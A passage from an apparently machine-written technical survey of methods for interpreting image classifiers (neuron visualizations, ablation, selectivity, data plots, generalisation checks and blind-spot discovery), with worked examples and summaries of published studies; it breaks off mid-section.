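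Axes probably matter because a non-linear function follows most layers. If the second network applied max(0, ·) to its units, u would change from −1.41 to 0 on every B image. The margin would become 0, and undoing the rotation would turn B1 into (1,1) instead of (0,2). The same function would not change the first network's activations, which are never negative on these images.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated a layer's values before the non-linear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Retraining could not undo the rotation. When they did this to several layers in turn, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had kept random weights.

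Even so, different networks may not end up with the same axes. Brown and colleagues also paired up the units of networks trained from different random starts, and even the best pairing was poor. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives more support to shared axes, with evidence that the responses of single units are not arbitrary even in deep layers. It also notes that a measure that ignores rotation cannot show whether networks share axes, which rules out using ordinary distances between images.

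Theory does not settle whether individual units are special in ordinary classifiers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks are sufficiently minimal and the task is sufficiently hard, a linear match between their adjacent layers implies that their single units match too. Many classifiers have more units than they need, so the theorem may not cover them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that activation functions make some directions special, but treats the alignment of a network's activations with those directions as an empirical question.

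### Selective units and what happens without them

Suppose a unit's picture is accurate and shows something recognisable. It is tempting to infer that the network depends on that unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested a version of this inference using class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one with the same average activation for every class scores 0. In the worked example, x averages 3 on class A and 1 on class B, so it scores 0.5, and so does y. After the rotation and max(0, ·), u scores 1 and v scores 0. The index therefore depends on the choice of axes, as neuron pictures do.

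Morcos and colleagues removed units by fixing their activations at zero (ablation) and measured the damage. In a small digit classifier, selectivity was almost unrelated to damage (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They warned that activation maximization may be misleading if it leads people to focus on highly selective units.

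The warning goes further than the data support, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they did not measure selectivity for features. A unit that detects wheels perfectly might have an activation of 1 on three classes of vehicle and 0 on seven classes of animal. Its class selectivity would be only 0.64, although its picture would be clear and correct.

The same paper links ablation to generalisation. As more units were removed, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across 96 training settings, each tried twice, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. How a network uses its units therefore contains useful information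 about generalisation, but this test extracts it by counting errors, without anyone looking at a picture.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed one unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

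For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. Almost any disturbance looks serious if you pick the worst of 365 classes, so the important result is that removing a random direction did less concentrated damage than removing a unit. I think the drop in the worst-affected class is more relevant to finding blind spots than overall accuracy is.

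### Training without selectivity

Ablation has limits of its own. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may do nothing, and it would be wrong to conclude that the information is unimportant. Removal also tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place, and so cannot show whether training needed such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got around this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

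loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalising selective units cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selective units lowered accuracy in every network tested.

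The rotation example suggests that training could satisfy the penalty without changing much, by turning the axes so that no single unit is selective. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so hidden selectivity seems quite possible there. Those layers are close to the ones that people most often plot.

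These results show that a convolutional classifier can do well without very class-selective units, so a lack of recognisable class units is clearly not a sign of a bad classifier. They don't show whether a particular network uses the selective units it has, which matters to someone diagnosing that network. Zhou and colleagues give decent evidence that some networks do use them.

### When the damage does not show in a plot

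Ablation also shows that plots of a network's hidden layers can miss damage that lowers its accuracy. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on handwritten Japanese characters and removed units from its first layer. Accuracy on one class fell by 30.9 percentage points. They made UMAP plots of each layer before and after the removal, and measured how many of the six dots nearest each image shared its class. This measure barely changed in the hidden layers. The misclassified images lost their separate clusters only in the plot of the output layer.

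A change to the worked example shows how this can happen. If damage to an earlier layer lowered x by 3 on every image, the distances between images would stay the same, but the margin of each A image would fall from 2 to −1. The classes would be as well separated as before, but the A images would be on the wrong side of the next layer's boundary. A plot of a layer doesn't show where that boundary lies unless the investigator adds it, for example by colouring the dots by predicted class. I can't say that this happened in the Japanese-character network, since UMAP might also have hidden some of the change.

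Meyes and colleagues also plotted units, and found that the units most active for a class, those most selective for it and those whose removal most affected its classification formed different groups. So a striking picture of the images that most activate a unit is weak evidence of how much the network depends on that unit.

### Making the claim testable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complain that researchers too often stop once they have a striking picture. They say such a picture encourages researchers to assume that it represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

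Even an image that exactly maximizes a unit's activation can look unlike the images the unit detects. Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a unit that detects random static. If its activation rises with an image's probability under a Gaussian distribution, the image that activates it most is plain grey, because every pixel then has its most likely value. Samples from that distribution look like static and almost never look grey.

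They propose turning the picture into a prediction that could be wrong. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to yield a specific prediction. Finding some units that respond to curves is a specific result but a weak one, since such units could exist without affecting how the network classifies images. A stronger claim is that removing curve units will lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that removing more selective units will lower it more. The rival claim is that the network stores curves in combinations of units, in which case removing the best combination should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

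The test requires photographs that contain the feature, so to test for an unknown trigger, an investigator must first guess what it looks like.

### Learned directions instead of units

If a network stores features in combinations of units, that would also explain why many neuron pictures make little sense. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) repeats the observation that many of them look like "strange mixtures of ideas". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Even an accurate picture of one may be a blend that matches none of the things it responds to.

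One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in the layer. Three features can share two units if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the second feature is present, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and setting negative values to 0 removes the two false readings. When the second and third are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the projection gives only 0.5 for each of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Because the first unit changes with all three features, a picture of that unit alone can't properly describe any one of them.

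Features can lie along combinations of units for reasons other than superposition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that this can happen even when a non-linear function makes the units' axes special and there are enough units for every feature.

If units are the wrong thing to look at, the investigator can look for better directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder. It learns directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates an image's activations a by

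a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and most of the strengths f are zero. The investigator then makes pictures for the strengths. In the first network of the worked example, the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives back u, the quantity that separates the classes. If someone turns the layer's axes, the right directions turn with them, so this approach mostly removes the dependence on axes.

Learned directions still depend on the data. The third unit is never above zero in the six images, so an autoencoder trained on them could describe them perfectly with directions that ignore s, and training would not push it to find one that includes s. Visualizing every learned direction would then miss the fault that visualizing every unit could catch. PCA would also miss s, because s has no variance across these images. When the fault may be absent from the data, I would therefore inspect learned directions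 as well as the units, not in place of them.

Some units are also easier to read than others. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond similarly in independently trained models. They ran 50,000 generated images through pairs of vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept pairs of units that were each other's closest match by correlation. The number of shared units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall by about 60%.

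Dravid and colleagues also examined several hundred units from OpenCLIP, a family of image-text models. They used GPT-5.4, a model that can read images, to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each unit reflected a single coherent feature. As the OpenCLIP models grew, this was judged true more often for shared units and less often for the rest. Dravid and colleagues call this judgement a proxy, and it covers only the strongest activations. The OpenCLIP models are also large and general-purpose, while the class selectivity experiments used fairly small classifiers.

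If the pattern holds for classifiers, a random unit from a large classifier will be harder to interpret than one from a small classifier, and concentrating on units that networks share would save a lot of effort. That seems sensible for finding spurious cues that many networks learn from the same kind of photographs. It would work poorly for finding a trojan, because a trigger planted in one network should have no counterpart in the others.

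## Judging whether the network generalises

A large classifier can label every training image correctly without learning anything that helps with a new one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving the training images random labels and training as usual. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, where guessing is right about 10% of the time.

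| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | True | 100 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three fully connected layers | True | 100 | 52.39 |
| Three fully connected layers | Random | 100 | 10.48 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels without changing the training settings, and this took only a few times longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on over a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n images of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, such a network needs 103,072 weights, while the small Inception has about 1.6 million.

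A network that fits random labels must have memorised its training images, because random labels have no pattern to learn. When only some of the labels were random, the networks learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. The two networks in each pair in the table have nearly the same training accuracy, so a picture would be useful if it looked different for each of them.

### Neuron pictures of overfitted networks

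Nguyen and colleagues tried to judge generalisation from neuron visualizations in the supplement to their 2016 paper. They trained CaffeNet on 10%, 25% and 100% of the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, with the same number of weight updates each time. The networks trained on 10% and 25% of the images reached 100% training accuracy, but only 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on held-out validation images. The network trained on all the images reached 79.5% on its training images and 57.4% on the validation images.

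They then used their image generator to make three pictures for each of several output units, each starting from a different random code. The pictures from the two overfitted networks were recognisable but worse than those from the network trained on everything. This is a point in favour of neuron pictures, because someone who judged the networks by training accuracy would have picked one of the overfitted ones.

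Nguyen and colleagues made pictures from a single network every 10,000 training steps. The pictures started out blurry and became clearer as accuracy rose, at least over the first 200,000 steps. They concluded that picture quality correlates with validation accuracy.

The evidence for that is thin. The paper doesn't say whether the pictures from the 25% network looked better than those from the 10% network, so the comparison amounts to picking the best of three networks, which a random choice would do one time in three. It relies on judging the pictures by eye and reports no ratings from people who didn't know which network was which. It acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is to people.

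The difference in quality may also have other causes. The generator had learned to rebuild images from the representations of a well-trained CaffeNet, so it may produce better pictures for networks that resemble one. Nguyen and colleagues note that it still produced sensible pictures for the overfitted networks, which suggests that this effect is small. The overfitted networks had also seen fewer different images, which might have made their pictures worse whether or not they had memorised anything.

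Neither overfitted network had only memorised its training data, since 20.2% accuracy is about 200 times what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. A network trained on random labels would have been a much stronger test, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include one. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained networks are evidence against a general rule that clearer pictures mean better generalisation, because they gave much clearer pictures than standard networks but were usually slightly less accurate.

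Nguyen and colleagues found an exception themselves when they compared classes within one network. Pictures for the 15 classes with the lowest accuracy looked as good as those for the 15 with the highest. They attributed this to pairs of nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A class picture shows what raises the logit for that class, but the network classifies a photograph of that class correctly only if no other logit is higher. A unit can therefore have an excellent picture even if the network usually gets its class wrong.

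### Why training images form clean clusters

Plots of training images have a more basic problem. If training continues long after the network has fitted its labels, the penultimate-layer representations of the training images in each class tend to converge on a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse.

A two-class example shows why it happens. Suppose that the last layer computes a margin m for each image, which is positive if the network favours the image's training label. The usual training loss is

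ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If two images from the same class have margins of 1 and 3, their losses are 0.31 and 0.05, which average 0.18. Moving both images to the point halfway between them makes both margins 2 and lowers the average loss to 0.13. The loss curve is convex, so moving every image to the mean of its class never increases the average loss.

Images in a class may also differ in directions that do not affect the margin. These differences make the representations longer without reducing the loss. Training often penalises large weights, which indirectly favours short representations and so tends to remove these differences. The same argument works for more than two classes.

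The argument applies whatever the images show, as long as the network is flexible enough to put each training image wherever the loss is lowest. The random-label experiments suggest that large networks come close to this. If half the photographs labelled "truck" are really of cats, training still moves them towards the same point as the real trucks. Complete collapse gives a silhouette score of 1, because the average distance within a class is zero.

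A plot that preserved every distance would therefore show these clusters too, so they are not artefacts of t-SNE or UMAP. The plot would pass all the checks for distortion described earlier, yet the network might still do no better than guessing on new images. A plot of training images coloured by their training labels mostly repeats what training accuracy already shows. Held-out images are different because their labels were not used in training, so training could not have grouped them by those labels directly. They cluster by true class only if the network uses features that new images share with the training images.

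### Plotting the mislabelled images

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, drew plots that show the difference. They gave random labels to half the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier, until it had memorised them. They then made UMAP plots of ten classes at three moments: before training, at the epoch with the highest test accuracy, and at the end. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

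The plots for each moment showed correctly labelled training images, test images, and mislabelled training images, with the mislabelled images grouped either by the random labels used in training or by their true classes. The table summarises how well the classes separated in the final layer.

| Images | Grouped by | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | True class | Separate | Separate |
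| Mislabelled | Random label | Mixed | Separate |
| Mislabelled | True class | Separate | Mixed |

At the best epoch, the test images were also separate. By the last epoch, the network had grouped the mislabelled images by their random labels, mixing their true classes. A plot of the whole training set at that point, coloured by training label, would have shown clean clusters even though half of the labels were random.

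The choice of layer matters too. At layer 15, the mislabelled images still showed some grouping by true class at the end of training, and the plots showed no sign of the memorisation that was visible in the final layer. Someone who plotted only layer 15 would have missed the memorisation. The plots at this depth were also noisier, so reading them takes more judgement.

Stephenson and colleagues supplemented the plots with a measure of how easily flat boundaries can separate the classes in each layer. They used 50 images from each of the 100 classes and repeated the analysis with ten random seeds. When the mislabelled images were grouped by their random labels, this measure was close to its theoretical minimum at the best epoch. By the end of training it had risen sharply, but only in the later layers.

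They then tested whether memorisation depended on those layers. They restored the last convolutional layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch and left every other layer unchanged. This network was more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best network from early in training. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the plots because it changes the network and measures the effect.

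Their explanation is that the network learns true classes first because the effects of random labels mostly cancel out early in training. Suppose that a unit's activation is one above its average on each of 100 correctly labelled cats. These images all change the weight from this unit to the "cat" output in the same direction, and their contributions add up to 100. For 100 images labelled "cat" at random, the activation is as likely to be one below average as one above, so the contributions typically add up to only about 10 in either direction. The network therefore starts by learning what real cats have in common, and at this stage it gives many mislabelled images their true class instead of their assigned label.

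Investigators usually don't know which training labels are wrong, so they can rarely make this exact comparison. In practice, they can instead plot held-out images coloured by true class. Stephenson and colleagues made no neuron visualizations, so their study doesn't show whether these would have revealed the memorisation.

### Does visible separation predict accuracy?

If held-out images form clear clusters by true class, we might expect high accuracy. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) tested this in *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design* on four datasets, none of which came from the layers of a neural network. Three contained features that fixed programs had measured from images, such as colour and texture, and the fourth, Madelon, was synthetic. They made t-SNE plots of the features, then trained nearest-neighbour, support vector machine and random forest classifiers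 on the same features.

They measured visible separation much as Meyes and colleagues did, by the share of each dot's six nearest neighbours that are in the same class. The table gives this share for the test data, alongside the highest test accuracy they report.

| Data | Same-class neighbours (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corel photographs, 10 features | 22 | 35 |
| Madelon, all 500 features | 51 | 66 |
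| Skin lesions, all 369 features | 62 | 78 |
| Parasites and impurities | 68 | 93 |
| Madelon, best 20 features | 74 | 89 |
| Parasites only | 82 | 95 |
| Corel photographs, all 150 features | 83 | 92 |

The two columns rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But seven rows from four datasets are a small sample, and the datasets have different numbers of classes, which changes what counts as a high score in either column. For example, always guessing "benign" for the skin lesions would be right 64% of the time, so 78% is not impressive.

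The parasite data are the clearest exception. The data were microscope images of parasites and impurities, with the impurities scattered over almost the whole plot. Nearest neighbours got 82% right, but a support vector machine got 93% because it could find boundaries that the plot did not show. Rauber and colleagues conclude that visible separation is good evidence that a problem is easy, but visible overlap is weaker evidence that it is hard.

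A plot of training images can overstate how well features separate the classes in new images, as happened with the skin lesions. Rauber and colleagues picked the 20 features that best separated benign from malignant lesions in the training images. In the plot of those images, the share of same-class neighbours rose from 65% to 72%, but in the plot of test images it stayed at about 62%. The training plot improved because they had used the training labels to choose the features.

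Training a network uses the labels far more heavily than choosing 20 features does. So the link between separation and accuracy in these experiments gives some support for reading plots of held-out images, but none for reading plots of a network's training images. The link also concerns how hard a classification problem is before anyone has trained a classifier, which is what Rauber and colleagues wanted to predict.

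### People estimating accuracy from a plot

In *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues tested how well people can judge a classifier's accuracy when the plot shows the images themselves. Each of 72 participants recruited online saw 400 small images from four classes, arranged so that similar ones tended to be close together. A coloured border around each image showed the class a nearest-neighbour classifier had predicted for it. Participants could zoom in and move around the plot before setting a slider to the percentage of predictions they thought were right.

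The classifiers had accuracies of roughly 50%, 75% and 100%. On average, participants overestimated the accuracy of the least accurate classifier by 4 percentage points for pictures of clothing and 8 for photographs of animals. They underestimated the accuracy of the most accurate one by 11 points for clothing and 16 for animals. So they could tell good classifiers from bad ones, but their estimates understated the difference. Their estimates were still better than those from cross-validation, a standard way of estimating accuracy from labelled images, which used only 20 images here.

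Grossmann and colleagues compared nine layouts of images, from nearly random to tightly packed clusters, and found no significant effect on error, time or confidence. Each layout had only eight participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Participants who took longer made smaller errors, and the researchers suspect that people simply zoomed in on part of the display and checked the labels there.

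If that is right, participants were estimating accuracy by counting mistakes in a sample, and a plain grid of images would have worked just as well. The result doesn't support judging accuracy from the shape of clusters. With dots instead of images, participants could not have checked whether a prediction was right.

### M-PHATE: following the units through training

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which plots hidden units instead of images and follows them through training. Each dot is one unit at one epoch, so the plot for a network with 192 hidden units, followed for 300 epochs, has 57,600 dots. M-PHATE belongs with the plots of units described earlier, not with either of the two main views.

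The program records every unit's activations on a fixed set of images at every epoch. It then standardises them by subtracting the unit's mean over the images and dividing by its standard deviation. A unit with activations 1, 2 and 3 on three images becomes identical to one with 10, 20 and 30. The squared distance between two standardised units is 2p(1 − r), where p is the number of images and r is the correlation between the units' activations. The dots for units that respond to the same images should therefore end up close together.

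The program gives two dots a similarity above zero only if they are different units at the same epoch or the same unit at different epochs. For two units i and j at the same epoch, the similarity is

exp(−(dᵢⱼ/σᵢ)^α)

where d is the distance between them, σᵢ is the distance from unit i to its kth nearest neighbour and α controls how quickly similarity falls. For one unit at two epochs the formula is exp(−d²/ε²), with the same ε for all units. These similarities become the probabilities of a random walk that steps from dot to dot. PHATE, an existing plotting method, compares where walks from different dots end up after several steps, and places dots close together if their walks end in similar places.

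Gigante and colleagues measured how well the M-PHATE plot preserved neighbours. For a digit classifier, it kept 95% of each unit's ten nearest epochs, but only 26% of its ten nearest units at the same epoch. The other methods kept between 5% and 19% of those neighbouring units. The M-PHATE plot is therefore a good guide to how a unit changes over time, but not to which units resemble one another at a given epoch.

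To study generalisation, researchers trained eight versions of a small digit classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Some used dropout, which switches off random units during training, or penalties on large weights or activations. One was trained with random labels and another on images made of random pixels. As a measure of spread, the researchers summed the variance of the plotted dots over all epochs for each network, then compared it with the gap between validation and training loss.

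In the main experiment, Gigante and colleagues computed the activations from validation images. They then repeated the experiment with training images to support their claim that M-PHATE can indicate generalisation without validation data. The table gives the results for six of the networks.

| Network | Gap | Spread, validation images | Gap in repeat | Spread, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
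| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 | −0.09 | 59 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 | 0.02 | 77 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 | 0.04 | 35 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Networks with a larger gap had less spread, with a rank correlation of −0.98 in the main experiment and −0.95 in the repeat. Gigante and colleagues' explanation is that a memorising network has to rely on tiny differences between images, so most of its units ignore most images and look alike. They say dropout makes units develop in different directions, which reduces the network's dependence on these differences.

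The row for random labels doesn't fit this explanation well. Assuming the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A network that has learned nothing about the labels of new images can't average much below that on them. Since the gap is only 0.15, the training loss must also have been above about 2.1. It would have been near zero if the network had memorised its labels. The network had therefore barely fitted its random labels, so its low spread can't be a sign of successful memorisation and might instead mean that it had learned very little.

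A small gap also doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because a network that guesses on both training and validation images has no gap. The network trained on random labels and the one trained with an L1 penalty on activations had nearly the same gap and spread, although only the second had labels that were related to the images.

The spread has no fixed scale, either. For the dropout network it was 382 in one version of the experiment and 59 in the other, so an investigator could not judge from a single value whether a network generalises. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable, but the evidence comes from eight small networks on one easy dataset. The different penalties could also affect the spread directly, regardless of their effect on generalisation. A fair test would use many networks that were trained in the same way but differ in test accuracy.

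### Measuring accuracy directly

A few held-out images are enough to detect outright memorisation. On 20 labelled photographs that neither had seen, the small Inception network trained on true labels would get about 17 right and the one trained on random labels about two. Distinguishing between two decent networks takes more images, because the margin of error for a network that is 85% accurate is about 7 percentage points with 100 images and about 2 with 1,000. Nobody has shown that people can estimate accuracy nearly this precisely by reading neuron visualizations or plots of data.

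A data plot of held-out images also doesn't save any labelling. To see whether the clusters match the true classes, the investigator has to colour the dots by true class, and with those labels a program can count the errors exactly. The plot can still help show which classes the network mixes up, or which layer mixes them.

Someone who has a network but no suitable test set could probably collect and label 100 photographs in an hour or two, and would learn more from them than from neuron pictures or M-PHATE plots of training images, even though those need no held-out labels. Class selectivity cannot replace a test set either, since penalising it raised test accuracy in one of the networks described earlier and lowered it slightly in another.

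A classifier can still score well on held-out data while relying on a spurious cue, as with the white squares in Birchfield's example. Nguyen and colleagues' snapshots from training may show another case. Early pictures for the class "swimming trunks" suggested that the unit responded to people against a blue ocean, and the pictures didn't show mainly the trunks until around 300,000 steps.

If most of the validation photographs of swimming trunks also showed the sea, accuracy on them would not reveal whether the network relied on the sea, but a picture of the unit might. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the early network on trunks photographed indoors, so the pictures only suggest what it relied on. An investigator could still use them to decide which photographs to collect, then measure accuracy on those to find out whether the network generalises beyond the beach.

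## Finding faults that the available images display

If the labelled images include examples of a fault, an investigator can begin without neuron visualizations or data plots. A program can list the images the network gets wrong and count how often it confuses each pair of classes, producing a table called a confusion matrix. This takes seconds and includes every error, but a list of 500 errors does little to show what they have in common. A neuron visualization or data plot is worth making here if it reveals a pattern that someone reading the list would miss or take much longer to find.

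### Wrong labels and planted triggers

A wrong label is easy to confirm once someone looks at the right image. In their 2016 study of hidden layers, Rauber and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of 2,000 training images of house-number digits and marked the classification errors with triangles. Their convolutional network misclassified only two of these images, and one of the two had an incorrect label. They found it through the plot, but they could have found it just as quickly from a list of the misclassified images.

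A plot can help more when there are many errors, because a viewer can spot at a glance a dot deep inside the wrong cluster, which would be one of hundreds of entries in a list. The same study's plot of CIFAR-10 test photographs contained over 400 errors, most of them in the middle, where the classes overlapped. One automobile was deep inside the cluster of trucks, and the photograph does look much like a truck.

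In *DendroMap*, Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues tested whether arranging the images differently makes this kind of search easier. Their program builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar groups of representations, then draws it as nested rectangles, each filled with thumbnails and labelled with the classifier's accuracy on that group. Twenty students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning used both this display and a t-SNE plot modified to show thumbnails on a regular grid instead of scattered dots.

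One of the seven tasks was to find a probable labelling error among the misclassified images of a class. The researchers had no list of true labelling errors, so they judged the answers themselves. They rated 15 of 20 answers as reasonable with DendroMap and 12 of 20 with the t-SNE grid, a difference too small to show that either was better. Completion times did not differ significantly on any task. Participants preferred DendroMap, and gave it 6.65 out of 7 for wanting to use it again, against 5.80 for the grid.

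Another task was nearly the reverse of a search for blind spots. Participants had to find two large groups within a class that the network classifies well, and the groups they chose averaged about 93% accuracy with DendroMap and 92% with the grid. No task required them to find a group with low accuracy. Bertucci and colleagues illustrate that use with an invented engineer, who zooms into a cluster of faces with 58% accuracy and notices that the network mixes up men with boys and women with girls. All four are classes in the dataset, so a confusion matrix would have shown him the same thing. The study also didn't include an unsorted grid of thumbnails, so we can't tell whether either arrangement helped.

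A trojan is harder to notice than a wrong label, because its trigger can be tiny. But if some of the test images contain the trigger, they will be among the errors. In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They added a little pattern to some of the training images from one class and changed their labels to another class. They then trained a small convolutional network, which was still 90% accurate on clean test images, and plotted 600 test images, 20 of which contained the pattern.

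DeepView takes the classifier's decisions into account when it measures the distance between two images. It divides the straight line from one image to the other into short steps and adds up what changes along the way:

distance = Σ [(1 − λ) × change in class probabilities + λ × change in pixels]

Schulz and colleagues set λ to 0.65. Two pictures of the same bag, one with the pattern and one without, have nearly the same pixels, but the network's classification changes from "bag" to "trousers" somewhere between them, which adds to the distance. UMAP then arranges the dots. To colour the background of the plot, DeepView also estimates what image would belong at each position and runs it through the network.

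On the plot, some bags lay unexpectedly close to the trousers. Schulz and colleagues zoomed in and had the program draw images for several positions in that area. The images showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers.

The researchers had planted this pattern themselves, though, and did not test whether anyone else would find it or whether a simpler method would work. A confusion matrix might well have raised the same suspicion, because bags and trousers look nothing alike and a dozen or more bags classified as trousers would stand out. The images that DeepView draws are weighted combinations of the images in the plot, so the pattern could appear in them only because some of the plotted images already had it.

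### Two clusters for every digit

In Rauber and colleagues' plots of house-number images that the network had not trained on, each digit formed two clusters. They clicked on the dots and found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. A confusion matrix would not have shown this, because the two kinds of image have the same label and the network classified most images of both kinds correctly.

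The split suggested that the networks were using some of their capacity to represent a difference irrelevant to which digit is in the picture. To test this, Rauber and colleagues converted every image into a map of its edges, which looks much the same whether the digit or the background is darker. The double clusters disappeared. Test accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.3% for a fully connected network (1,030 more images classified correctly out of 26,000) and from 93.8% to 94.4% for a convolutional one (169 more).

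Acting on the plot improved the results in the experiment, at least for the weaker network. It is less clear whether removing the split caused the improvement, since an edge map also discards colour and shading. Other researchers already knew that evening out the contrast sometimes helps on this dataset, but according to Rauber and colleagues, they had not explained it in terms of light and dark digits.

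### Planting blind spots on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blind spots, so nobody can count how many a method has missed on ordinary photographs. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem by creating the blind spots themselves. They generated simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, with varying colours, sizes, textures and backgrounds, and trained 100 classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square.

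Each network had one to three blind spots, each a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square on a speckled background with text beside it. Every training picture that fitted a blind spot had the wrong label. After training, the networks were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. The test pictures all had correct labels.

The researchers then compared four programs that search for blind spots. Their own, PlaneSpot, takes the test images of one class and uses scvis, a method related to t-SNE, to reduce each image's penultimate-layer activations to two numbers. It adds a third number, the network's confidence in the class multiplied by a small weight. A clustering program then sorts the images into groups, choosing the number of groups automatically. PlaneSpot ranks the groups by their error rate times their number of errors.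 A group with 20 errors in 40 images scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so it ranks above a group with 30 errors in 300 images, which scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.

The other three programs skip the reduction to two dimensions:

- Spotlight searches the network's own representation directly.
- Domino uses the representation from CLIP, reduced to 128 dimensions with PCA.
- Barlow uses single units from an adversarially trained network. Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, designed it to be used with pictures of those units.

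Each program could return up to ten groups of images per network. A group counted towards a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that blind spot. A program found a blind spot if the groups that counted towards it together contained at least 80% of the blind spot's images.

Suppose a blind spot has 100 images, and the program returns a group of 50 images with 45 from the blind spot and a group of 40 with 36 from it. Both groups count towards finding the blind spot. If they do not overlap, they contain 81 of its 100 images, so the program has found it. But if the program returns a single group made up of two complete blind spots of 100 images each, it has found neither, because only half of the group's images belong to each blind spot.

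Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In networks that detect animals, vehicles or furniture, they planted blind spots such as photographs of zebras, or of elephants with people. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for this harder test. The table gives the average percentage of planted blind spots that each program found and, for the drawn pictures, the percentage of returned groups that did not count towards any blind spot.

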